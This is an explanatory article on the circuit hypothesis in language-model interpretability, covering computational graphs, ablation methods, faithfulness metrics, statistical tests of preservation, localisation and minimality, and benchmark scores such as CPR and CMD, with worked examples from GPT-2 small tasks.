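# The circuit hypothesis for language models as a testable claim

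## Circuits, tasks and ablation in a language model

The circuit hypothesis is the claim that a language model carries out each task mainly through a small part of its network, called a circuit, while the rest contributes little. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Tokens are words, pieces of words, or short strings of digits. Training sets the network's weights, and no programmer specifies how the network should compare two numbers or pick the right name to end a sentence. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how the trained network does such tasks by studying its weights and internal signals.

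### Where the idea came from

The idea of circuits began with image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They proposed that its basic units are features, patterns of neuron activity that respond to something recognisable such as a curve or a dog's head, and that the weights between features form circuits. Their clearest case is a group of neurons that respond to curves. Each receives strong positive weights, arranged along the shape of the curve, from earlier, cruder curve detectors, and negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation. A researcher can more or less work out the procedure from the weights. Olah and colleagues also used their understanding of the circuit to set the weights of a replacement by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

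In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues applied the approach to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. They started with toy versions of at most two layers. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues described a circuit in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The circuit has 26 components and completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

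At first, though, the claim that a circuit does a task was a description. Olah and colleagues called their claims "deliberately speculative". They argued that circuits are falsifiable, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what an edit to its weights will do. But they also conceded that interpretability had no shared way to evaluate its results, so researchers had no agreed standard for when to withdraw a claim about a circuit. To measure how well a circuit does a task, one has to define the parts of the model, what counts as doing the task, and what it means to run one part of the model without the rest.

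### The model as a graph

A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

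A computational graph represents this machinery as nodes and edges. Each node is an operation, and an edge from node $u$ to node $v$ means that $v$ takes the output of $u$ as an input. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) uses the heads and MLPs as nodes, and adds input nodes for the token vectors and output nodes for the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.

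One might expect edges only between neighbouring layers. In a transformer every node can feed every later one, and the reason is the residual stream, a running total that each position of the text carries up through the layers. A component takes the total as its input and adds its own output back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out the total after layer $\ell$ as

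$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the vector of the input token and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is itself the sum of the outputs of the heads in layer $k$. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, which complicates the sums without changing the picture.) The input to a late component is thus a sum with a separate term for each component before it, and each term gets its own edge.

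GPT-2 small has 11,611 edges if we treat the token vectors as a single input node. But a head uses its input in three roles, as query, key and value. The query and key determine which positions the head reads from, and the value determines what information it takes from them. Counting a separate edge for each role gives 32,491 edges, close to the roughly 32,000 that Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) report for the same model in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

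So the graph depends partly on what researchers choose as nodes. A coarser graph can use whole layers, and a finer one can use individual neurons or a separate copy of each head for each token position. Wang and colleagues chose the last option, and their 26 heads make up 1.1% of all head-position pairs. Much recent work uses features instead of components as nodes, as Barez and colleagues report, and often traces how the model handles one particular input. A circuit is therefore small only relative to a particular graph, and a percentage of edges in one graph can't be converted into a percentage in another.

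### A task is a dataset and a score

A description like "comparing two years" is too vague to measure, so Shi and colleagues define a task as a pair $\tau = (\mathcal{D}, s)$. The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ holds inputs $x$, each with reference information $y$ about what counts as a correct answer. The score $s$ turns the model's output on an input into a number, with higher numbers for better performance.

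Their running example is the greater-than task. Given "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", a sensible model should continue with a number above 73. The task comes from Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, who generated their sentences from a template with 120 nouns for things that last, such as "war" or "pilgrimage". (Their start years run from the twelfth to the eighteenth century, because GPT-2 treats most twentieth-century years as one token and so would not meet "19" and "73" as separate pieces. The 1973 sentence is only an illustration.) Write YY for the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ for the probability that the model gives to the two-digit number $y$. The score is

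$$s = \sum_{y > \mathrm{YY}} p_y \; - \sum_{y \le \mathrm{YY}} p_y .$$

Suppose a model reads the 1973 sentence and assigns probability 0.35 to "75", 0.25 to "79", 0.15 to "82", 0.10 to "45" and 0.05 to "73", with the remaining 0.10 spread over tokens that are not two-digit numbers. The valid years add up to 0.75. The invalid ones add up to 0.15, including "73", because the end year must be strictly greater than the start year. The score is 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60, on a scale from −1 to 1. Hanna and colleagues measured an average score of 0.817 for GPT-2 small over 10,000 sentences.

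The score doesn't show whether the model's output depends on the start year. A model that put all its probability on "99" for every sentence would get a perfect 1, since no start year in the dataset ends in more than 98. Hanna and colleagues therefore added a second measure, the probability of the year just after YY minus that of the year just before, to check for this dependence. A circuit that does well on a task scores well by that task's measure on that task's data, which can be a narrower ability than the task's everyday name suggests.

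### Circuit and complement

A circuit is a subgraph of the computational graph, made up of the input and output nodes and a subset of edges that together connect the input to the output. Its complement is the subgraph of all the other edges and their nodes. Because the graph is divided by edges, one component can belong to both subgraphs. For example, a head may send its output to one MLP through an edge in the circuit and to another through an edge in the complement.

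Hanna and colleagues proposed a circuit for greater-than with seven attention heads in the middle layers and the last four MLPs. In their account, the heads pick up the start year and pass it to the end of the sentence, where the MLPs raise the probability of later years. This is a hypothesis about which edges matter. The definition of a circuit doesn't make it true, since even a random path from input to output would count as one.

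### What the missing edges carry

Such a proposal cannot be tested by simply running the circuit alone and measuring its score, because the signals from components outside the circuit still need values. For example, the MLP in layer 10 was trained on a sum with one term for every earlier component, and the circuit supplies only some of those terms. Leaving out the rest sets them to zero, which is itself a choice of value. Every test of a circuit therefore involves ablation, which means replacing the signal on an edge or node with another value so that it no longer carries its usual information.

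Researchers mostly use three kinds of ablation. To see how they differ, consider an edge outside the circuit that runs from some head to the layer-10 MLP. Real signals are lists of hundreds of numbers, but suppose this one is a single number, the sum of a constant 5, present whenever the sentence mentions a start year, and a tenth of the year's last two digits. On the 1973 sentence, the edge normally carries 5 + 7.3 = 12.3.

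| Treatment of the edge | Value | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 12.3 | the constant part and the year 73 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | nothing |
| Mean ablation, average start year 50 | 10.0 | the constant part and an average year |
| Resample ablation, from 1901 | 5.1 | the constant part and the year 01 |

Zero ablation is the simplest kind, but the table shows its weakness. This edge never carries a value below 5, so zero is outside its normal range. Wang and colleagues point out that later components may rely on a signal's usual level as a built-in offset. A drop in the score could then just as easily come from losing that offset as from losing the year. They also found the results of zero ablation noisy in practice.

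Wang and colleagues turned to mean ablation, which replaces a signal with its average over a set of reference sentences. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the result depends heavily on which sentences are chosen. In their task with Mary and John, every sentence repeats one of the two names, and the model needs that repetition to find the answer. An average over those sentences would have left the repetition in the signal. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, and did so separately for each template so that each position kept its grammatical role.

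Resample ablation uses a value that the model actually produced on another input. Shi and colleagues mostly use a form called symmetric token replacement, in which the other input is a corrupted copy of the sentence with only the key tokens changed. Here "1973" becomes "1901". The sentence keeps its shape and most of its meaning, but the year now barely constrains the answer, since nearly every two-digit year comes after 01. The method first runs the 1901 sentence through the whole model and stores the output of every node. It then runs the 1973 sentence. In this second run, each node receives the newly computed signal along edges in the circuit and the stored one along all other edges, so information about the year 1973 can reach the output only along the circuit's edges.

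Conmy and colleagues use resample ablation, citing earlier work by Chan and others, because both zeros and averages can put the network into states that no real input would produce. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) consider both mean and resample ablation more principled than zero ablation or adding random noise, because both stay fairly close to the model's usual signals.

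In resampling, the stored signals remove the information about 1973 and also introduce a different year. Hanna and colleagues, who corrupted their data in the same way, note that a component which normally favours years above YY will now favour years above 01, and so raise the probability of wrong answers like "45". The circuit has to produce the right answer while the rest of the network pushes towards a different one, which is harder than if the rest carried no information about the year.

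Exchanging the roles gives the complement. The circuit's edges carry the stored 1901 signals and all the others work normally, which "knocks out" the circuit. In both cases the entire network runs, with some of its signals overwritten. The output of circuit $C$ on input $x$, written $C(x)$, therefore always depends on an ablation, even where the formula does not show one. Miller and colleagues found that the choice of ablation can considerably change how a circuit is judged.

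### Faithfulness

Once the circuit runs, one can compare it with the model. Faithfulness measures how closely its behaviour on the task matches that of the whole network. Shi and colleagues define it in a general form. Choose a function $F$ that gives the distance between the behaviour of model $M$ and that of circuit $C$ on one example, then average over the $n$ examples in the dataset:

$$\text{faithfulness of } C \text{ to } M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(M, C, x_i, y_i).$$

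A simple choice for $F$ is the absolute difference between the two scores, $|s(M(x), y) - s(C(x), y)|$. If the invented model above scores 0.60 on the 1973 sentence and a candidate circuit scores 0.45, $F$ is 0.15. Under this convention, a lower number means a more faithful circuit, and zero means the two scores are equal.

It matters that the distance is calculated for each sentence before averaging. Suppose that on a second sentence the model scores 0.65 and the circuit 0.80, so the circuit is again off by 0.15, this time upwards. The model and circuit now have the same average score, 0.625, but the average distance is still 0.15 because they disagree on both sentences. The circuit is meant to reproduce the model's behaviour, including its mistakes, so a circuit that scores higher than the model is as unfaithful as one that scores lower by the same amount.

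A faithfulness score is more than *Zoom In* provided, but it is not yet conclusive. Wang and colleagues reported a score of 0.2 for their circuit, and Shi and colleagues object that the significance of this score is unclear without a reference point. A random subgraph of the same size might do nearly as well or much worse.

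## Turning the circuit hypothesis into a testable claim

A faithfulness score can't count for or against the circuit hypothesis until someone spells out what the hypothesis predicts. Shi and colleagues do so by describing an idealised circuit, which has three properties in full:

- Preservation: the circuit alone performs the task as the whole model does.
- Localisation: without the circuit, the model can no longer perform the task.
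- Minimality: the circuit has no spare parts, so removing any edge changes its performance.

The hypothesis then becomes a claim that such a circuit exists. Fix a model $M$, a task $\tau$, a method of ablation, a tolerance for how large a difference still counts as no difference, and a limit $k$ on the number of edges. The claim is

$$\exists\, C \;\text{ with }\; |\mathcal{E}_C| \le k :\quad \mathrm{Preservation}(C) \,\wedge\, \mathrm{Localisation}(C) \,\wedge\, \mathrm{Minimality}(C),$$

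where $|\mathcal{E}_C|$ is the number of edges in $C$. In words, at least one circuit with no more than $k$ edges has all three properties under that ablation and tolerance. Changing any of the fixed quantities gives a different claim, which may have a different answer. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, warns that the circuit a search returns can be highly sensitive to the performance metric and the threshold. The limit $k$ does not come from Shi and colleagues, who write of "small subnetworks" but never say how many edges would be too many.

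### Why the claim needs all of its parts

The whole model has preservation, since it behaves exactly like itself. It also has localisation, because if we knock out every edge at once, each signal comes from the 1901 sentence and nothing about 1973 can reach the output. A hypothesis that required only these two properties would be true of every model, and no data could count against it.

Preservation and minimality together are almost as easy to get. We can start with the whole model and delete edges one at a time, keeping each deletion only if the behaviour stays within the tolerance. The graph is finite, so this always ends with a circuit that can't lose another edge without exceeding the tolerance. Sun describes circuit discovery in roughly these terms, as a search for a minimal subgraph that keeps the model's performance within a margin $\varepsilon$. But a circuit found this way might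 be nearly as big as the model, and the rest of the model might also be able to do the task.

Localisation excludes that last possibility, but it isn't enough either. If a model needs signals from two heads to answer, knocking out the path through one head destroys the ability, even though that path alone can't do the task. The path satisfies localisation but not preservation.

A minimal circuit is not necessarily small. Shi and colleagues define minimality in one place as having no redundant edges and in another as being "as small as possible", and their test checks for redundant edges. If every edge of a model mattered to a task, the whole model would have all three ideal properties, yet the circuit hypothesis would be false. The hypothesis therefore needs the size limit $k$, and test results for a circuit should be reported with its size.

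### One circuit, some circuit, every task

Researchers usually test the narrower claim that a particular candidate, such as the published greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small, has the ideal properties. If the candidate fails, it is wrong somewhere, perhaps because it includes edges that do nothing or omits a few that matter, and a corrected version might still pass.

The existence claim is easy to confirm, since one small circuit that meets the ideal is enough. Refuting it by trial and error is infeasible because there are more than $10^{780}$ ways to choose 1% of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. Many of those choices don't connect input to output, but too many remain to test. Evidence against existence has to come from an argument about how the model works or, more weakly, from many good searches that all fail to find such a circuit.

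The broadest claim is that models do all their tasks using circuits. One task without an ideal circuit would refute it if we take "all" literally. But few people would abandon the idea over a single exception, and a weaker claim about most tasks could survive several. Six circuits that passed every test would show only that circuits exist for those six tasks, which researchers probably picked because they looked simple enough to have one.

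### Two paths that do the same job

A model can do a task with a few well-defined parts and still have no ideal circuit. Suppose a model does the greater-than task through two paths. On path A, a head reads the start year and passes it to an MLP, which raises the probability of later years at the output. Path B does the same with a different head and MLP, and the two paths share no edges. Either path alone gives a score of 0.8, and both together also give 0.8. A score made of probabilities can behave roughly like this because it can't rise above 1. Ablating a path removes its contribution, and no other edge in the model affects the score.

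| Candidate circuit | Score of the circuit alone | Score of the rest of the model | Property it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 0.8 | 0.8 | localisation |
| Path B | 0.8 | 0.8 | localisation |
| Paths A and B | 0.8 | 0 | minimality |

No other choice of edges works either. To preserve the behaviour, a circuit needs one complete path, say A. To localise it, the circuit must also include at least one edge from B, because otherwise B still produces the behaviour when the circuit is removed. But as long as A is intact, the edge from B doesn't affect the circuit's score, so the circuit isn't minimal. The existence claim is therefore false for this model at any $k$, even though only six edges produce the behaviour.

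The result reverses if both heads feed the same MLP, so that the two paths share the edge from that MLP to the output. Path A then meets the ideal, because knocking it out cuts the shared edge and disables path B too. Path B meets the ideal for the same reason, so the model has two ideal circuits, each omitting a head that could also perform the task. The existence claim doesn't require a circuit to be unique. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap.

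The two-path case comes from Wang and colleagues, who imagined two identical circuits, A and B, running in parallel, with an OR combining their results. They wanted an explanation to include both because the model uses both, and their definition of minimality allows this. It counts a component as needed if the component matters once some set of other components is removed. Removing A makes B matter, and vice versa, so both pass. In principle, though, checking a component means searching every set of the others, and for each of the 26 heads in their circuit there are $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, such sets. Shi and colleagues object to this exhaustive enumeration. Their own test removes one edge at a time from an otherwise intact circuit, which makes it practical to run but unable to detect this kind of redundancy.

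*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) treats this problem as overdetermination, the philosophers' term for an effect with several causes that would each have been enough. The paper cites evidence that redundancy is very common in trained networks, including that engineers can prune them without losing much performance. It also describes a variant in which a backup becomes active only after the main component fails. Simple ablation finds the main component but misses the backup. A circuit made of only the main components then fails localisation, because the backup takes over. Adding the backup makes the circuit fail minimality, because the backup contributes nothing while the main components work.

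Standard search methods have this limitation too. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) sorts connections into AND, OR and ADDER gates (in an ADDER, each input contributes its share) and reports that patching in only one direction can't fully recover the OR gates. The method in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) first removes the main components, then looks for parts whose ablation now does more damage. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, it recovered the backups known from earlier work.

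Not every task shows such backups. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how models represent whether something is alive. Its experiment removed the animacy circuit from GPT-2 and three newer models with three to four billion parameters, then searched the remaining graph for a replacement. The original circuits had scored at least 0.85, while the best replacement in any model scored 0.0004 on the same scale. This is good evidence against a second, separate circuit, but weaker evidence against backups that share edges with the original, because the experiment had deleted those edges before the search.

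### What a statistical test assumes

Measurements on a finite dataset are noisy, so Shi and colleagues phrase each property as a statistical hypothesis. Their tests have five components, which the table illustrates by comparing a candidate circuit with random ones.

| Component | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Variable of interest | a quantity that describes the candidate | its faithfulness |
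| Reference distribution | the values to compare it with | the faithfulness of 100 random circuits |
| Null hypothesis | a statement that the test assumes until the data make it implausible | the candidate beats at most 90% of random circuits |
| Test statistic | a number whose distribution we know if the null is true | how many of the 100 the candidate beats |
| Confidence level and rejection region | the results that would be too surprising under the null | at 95% confidence, 96 or more |

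The last entry follows from the binomial distribution. A candidate that truly beats 90% of random circuits would beat at least 96 out of 100 about 2.4% of the time, which is below the 5% threshold for 95% confidence. It would beat at least 95 about 5.8% of the time, so 95 isn't enough. The 2.4% and 5.8% are p-values, the probabilities of a result at least this extreme if the null is true.

In that example the null counts against the circuit, so its proponents hope to reject it. The three idealised tests instead use the ideal itself as the null, and a circuit passes when the data fail to reject it. For preservation, the null is that the circuit and the model are about equally likely to outscore each other on a random example. For localisation, the null is that the complement's scores are statistically independent of the model's. For minimality, the null is that removing a given edge from the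 circuit has a larger effect than removing most edges from randomly added paths.

A pass can therefore mean that the circuit is close to ideal or that there was too little data to tell. Suppose we ran the preservation test on only five sentences and the circuit scored below the model on all five. Shi and colleagues allow either one a 40% to 60% chance of scoring higher, and with that tolerance their formula gives a p-value of 0.088. That is above 0.05, so a circuit that lost every comparison would pass. They acknowledge that they did not study how often their preservation and localisation tests miss a real failure. A fail is stronger evidence, but it only shows that the circuit falls short of the strict ideal.

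A tick in the paper's main table of verdicts means that the circuit passed the test. Readers can easily get this backwards because the caption defines a tick as a rejected null and a cross as a retained one, while the discussion and appendix treat retaining the null as success. The induction circuit has a tick for localisation with a p-value of 0.669, which is far too high to reject the null, so the caption must be wrong. The version that Shi and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference has the same caption.

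### The six circuits

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits that other researchers had used as benchmarks. Two are in compiled models, transformers whose weights a program called Tracr generates from a short piece of code. The true circuits in these models are known by construction, so they serve as a check on the tests. The other four are in trained models.

| Circuit | Task | Score | Model |
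|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr-R | reverse a short sequence | distance from the correct output | compiled transformer |
| Tracr-P | compute the proportion of tokens that are "x" | distance from the correct output | compiled transformer |
| Induction | continue a repeated sequence: "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" leads to "ley" | log probability of the correct token | two-layer transformer without MLPs |
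| Docstring | predict the next parameter name in the description of a Python function | logit of the correct name minus the highest logit among wrong ones | four-layer transformer without MLPs |
| Indirect object identification | finish the sentence about Mary and John | logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" | GPT-2 small |
| Greater-than | give an end year later than the start year | probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones | GPT-2 small |

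The candidate circuits come from different sources. Conmy and colleagues found the induction circuit with their automated search, and also simplified Hanna and colleagues' greater-than circuit into the version tested here. The induction test uses 40 passages of web text, each 300 tokens long. It uses zero ablation because the automated search did. The tests of the three other trained circuits use symmetric token replacement.

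Throughout, faithfulness is the squared difference between the circuit's score and the model's, and the significance level is 5%. The minimality test compares each edge with 10,000 random edges in GPT-2 small and 1,000 in the smaller models.

Both compiled circuits passed all three idealised tests. Among the trained circuits, induction passed two, docstring passed one, and the two from GPT-2 small passed none. These results date from 2024 and cover toy transformers and a model from 2019. Work on circuits has since moved to larger models and less tidy tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) covers addition, Boolean logic, exam-style science questions and other tasks in models of one to four billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and OLMo-2 families.

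### Where a task happens and what each part computes

Even if a circuit passed every test, we would know only where in the network the model does its task. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) divides a mechanistic explanation into what algorithm the model runs and where in the network it runs. One strategy is to find the circuit first and then interpret it. The other is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for a place in the network that implements it.

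Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, show that a circuit claim specifies little about the algorithm. They represent the claim as a causal model with only three variables: the input, the output, and a switch for whether the connections outside the circuit are cut. When those connections are cut, the language model should still produce the right behaviour. None of these variables represents the start year or a comparison between two numbers. On their account, ablation can show whether a model uses a concept but not how it does so.

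Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan and others, 2022) made bolder claims testable. In this method, a hypothesis consists of a graph of the model, a second graph that describes an algorithm, and a mapping from the algorithm's steps to parts of the model. A hypothesis therefore specifies what each part computes, and this determines which signals researchers may swap.

In the greater-than task, someone might claim that a certain head passes on the last two digits of the start year. If so, we should be able to replace its output on the 1973 sentence with its output on a sentence about a pilgrimage that began in 1573, without hurting performance. If the claim is that the head passes on only the tens digit, a sentence with 1578 should work too. Both hypotheses can involve the same edges, so the tests of Shi and colleagues can't distinguish them. Causal scrubbing can, provided the difference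 affects performance. The algorithm works backwards from the output, makes every swap the hypothesis permits, both inside and outside the circuit, and measures how much performance remains.

In a two-layer transformer without MLPs, the textbook account of induction at first recovered only 35% of the performance. The researchers raised this to 86% by letting information flow along more routes and by allowing the model to match three consecutive tokens instead of one. Induction also did best of the trained circuits that Shi and colleagues tested. The two studies used different data and hypotheses, so their results don't conflict, but they suggest that researchers can locate a computation fairly well and still describe it badly.

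These percentages are hard to interpret. One of the researchers later admitted in a comment to not really knowing what they mean, or whether such an explanation is mostly right or basically wrong. Even a high percentage can be misleading, because if two features always occur together in the dataset, causal scrubbing will accept a hypothesis that names the wrong one.

Causal abstraction, a framework from Geiger and colleagues, adds a prediction about how the output should *change*. We intervene on the proposed algorithm and on the network in parallel. Suppose the algorithm stores the start year in a variable, and the hypothesis places that variable in a particular group of heads. We run the network on the 1973 sentence but give those heads the outputs they had on a sentence with 1920, and we set the algorithm's variable to 20. The algorithm now permits any year after 20, so the network should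 start to favour answers like "45", which were wrong before. Causal scrubbing uses the algorithm only to decide which swaps should be harmless, without intervening on it.

Here too, testing one candidate does not test all the possible ones. Researchers have to choose which variables to look for and where, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that testing the wrong pairings of variable and location can miss real causal structure.

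## Whether the circuit behaves like the whole model

Of the ideal properties, researchers check preservation most often, and they usually report the result as a percentage. That percentage depends heavily on the formula used. In the example below, the same outputs give 97% under one formula and 183% under another.

### From outputs to a percentage

In the task with Mary and John, the usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Suppose a model and a candidate circuit produce these logit differences on four sentences:

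| Sentence | Model | Circuit | Gap | Circuit as a share of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 | 67% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 5.4 | +1.4 | 135% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.2 | −1.8 | 40% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 3.0 | +2.0 | 300% |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.4 | −0.1 | 135% |

Wang and colleagues average over the sentences first and divide afterwards. If $F$ is the average logit difference, circuit $C$ recovers a share $F(C)/F(M)$ of what model $M$ achieves, which is 3.4/3.5 or 97% here. For their own circuit in GPT-2 small, they found a gap of 0.46 to the model's 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87%. (Shi and colleagues quote 0.2 for this circuit, which doesn't match.)

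The trouble with this share is its zero point. Suppose the model still favours the right name by 0.5 when we ablate every edge. A circuit that did nothing at all would then recover 0.5/3.5, or 14%. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, therefore subtract the score of the empty circuit $\varnothing$, in which every edge carries an ablated signal:

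$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the average logit difference. An empty circuit now gets 0, and a circuit that matches the model's average gets 1. The circuit in the table gets 2.9/3.0, which is again 97%. The score can leave the range from 0 to 1. It exceeds 1 when the circuit outperforms the model and is negative when the circuit does worse than the empty one.

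The baseline can also make a circuit look better. Suppose the corrupted sentence swaps the two names, so that John becomes the right answer. With every edge ablated, the model favours John by 3.5, so $m(\varnothing)$ is −3.5. A circuit with an average logit difference of 2.1 recovers 60% of the model's logit difference under the first formula, but its normalised faithfulness is 5.6/7.0, or 80%.

Both formulas depend on only two logits. GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of 49%, so about half goes to other tokens. Suppose the model gives Mary 0.50, John 0.02 and everything else 0.48, while the circuit gives them 0.25, 0.01 and 0.74. Mary is 25 times as likely as John in both cases, so the circuit recovers 100% of the logit difference, even though it halves the probability of the right name.

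The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Conmy and colleagues used in their automated search, compares the full distributions:

$$D(M \,\|\, C) = \sum_{t} p_M(t)\,\ln\frac{p_M(t)}{p_C(t)},$$

where $t$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In this example it is about 0.15, provided the other tokens keep their relative probabilities. Because the divergence is never negative, a mismatch on one sentence can't offset a mismatch on another. The price is that it includes differences that have nothing to do with choosing between two names, so a low divergence is a stronger claim than preservation of the task.

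### Errors that cancel

The circuit in the table differs from the model by at least 1.4 on every sentence and by 1.8 on average, which is about half the model's average score. It still scores 97% because the sentences where it overshoots offset those where it falls short.

Miller and colleagues measured Wang and colleagues' circuit sentence by sentence and found that it matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Scores for the middle half of the sentences spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores were also systematically higher when the sentence introduced the names in one order than in the other. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit's scores should have low variance as well as a good average, since otherwise its components may partly serve to balance very high scores against very low ones. They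 also recommend reporting the worst case.

The enormous outliers come from dividing by very small numbers. If the model's logit difference on a sentence is 0.01 and the circuit's is 3, the circuit recovers 30,000%. This is harmless if we average the logit differences before dividing, but not if we calculate a percentage for each sentence and average those. In the table, dividing first gives 135% instead of 97%, and with the baseline of 0.5 it gives 183%. Miller and colleagues also found that dividing first gave substantially higher scores for the indirect-object circuit.

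*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* calculates a faithfulness ratio for each pair of a clean and a corrupted sentence before combining the results. The denominator is the model's separation between the two sentences. To avoid tiny denominators, the study keeps only pairs where the model gets both sentences right and separates them by more than 0.5. Requiring both sentences to be right is enough to remove more than half of the pairs for every model. The score therefore applies to cases the model handles clearly and provides little evidence about the rest.

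Researchers usually find a circuit by averaging the importance of each edge over many sentences, so the result could suit some sentences better than others. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that this averaging is not the main cause of the variation. Even when its experiment searched for a separate circuit for each sentence, the mismatch fluctuated as the circuit grew. In one case it was 0.267 with 31 edges, then rose to around 80 as more edges were added. Whether a circuit meets a threshold on a single sentence can therefore depend on where the search stops.

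Averages can also hide whether a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small prefers the right name in 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' sentences, so a circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model 99.3% of the time without reproducing any of its errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) compares the circuit's choice with the model's choice rather than with the correct answer, and reports agreement separately for the prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong.

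Faithfulness scores may not even rank circuits correctly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares candidate circuits of equal size, made by editing known reference circuits, on their faithfulness and their behaviour on new data. The more faithful candidate sometimes behaved worse, including under resample ablation. Wang and colleagues found a milder sign of this problem in 2022. A naive version of their circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer, was about as faithful as the full circuit.

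### One score for many sizes

Faithfulness usually rises as a circuit grows. Search methods normally rank all edges by importance, and the researcher decides how far down the list to go. To compare methods without that choice, Mueller and colleagues calculate $f$ for a series of circuits $C_k$, where $k$ is the largest proportion of the model's edges that the circuit may contain. They use ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarise the curve in two numbers:

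$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk.$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, so a perfect match at every size gives 0. Only CMD measures whether the circuit preserves the model's behavior, because it counts outperforming the model as a mismatch. CMD uses the absolute difference from 1, so an overshoot at one size can't cancel a shortfall at another. But $f$ is computed from averages, so errors on individual sentences can still cancel.

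The benchmark covers the Mary and John task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Its language models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Random circuits had a CMD of about 0.7. The best methods reached 0.01 for the Mary and John task in Llama 3.1 and 0.00 for arithmetic, but 0.18 for the harder science questions. In a 2025 competition on the same benchmark, new methods improved on the best earlier ones by about 0.01 on a few combinations of task and model (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also reported CMD for Llama 3.1.

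The integral in CMD gives small circuits very little weight, so a CMD of 0.01 is weaker support for the circuit hypothesis than it sounds. Half of the integral covers circuits with more than 50% of the edges. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing up to 1% of the edges and match the model perfectly from 2% onwards. With Mueller and colleagues' ten sizes, its CMD is 0.014, about as good as the best published results. If the circuits recover nothing until they contain more than half of the model, the CMD is 0.75, which is what random circuits got for indirect objects in GPT-2 small. CMD is useful for comparing search methods, but to test whether a *small* circuit preserves the behaviour, we need the faithfulness at one small size, which we can't get from the integral.

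The two measures can also describe different circuits. For any single series, CPR can be at most 1 + CMD, since $f$ is never more than $1 + |1 - f|$. Arad and colleagues list a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for the same search method on indirect objects in Gemma 2, so the two scores must come from different series. Presumably one series keeps the edges that help the task most, and the other keeps those with the largest effect in either direction.

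The high CPR shows that parts of a model can score much higher on a task than the whole model does. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of the right name, and they speculated that these heads protect the model from heavy losses when it is wrong. A circuit without them gets a higher score but no longer behaves like the model. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalizes methods that correctly identify such harmful components, because they include these components early, which lowers $f$. This is a fair objection to using CMD to grade search methods, but a circuit with the harmful components and too few of the helpful ones does behave differently from the model, so it should get a poor score for preserving the model's behavior.

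### How close is close enough

Mueller and colleagues avoid a cut-off, but presenting a single circuit requires one. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) reports that researchers generally take the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target, usually a faithfulness of at least 80% on held-out data. The animacy study uses 85%.

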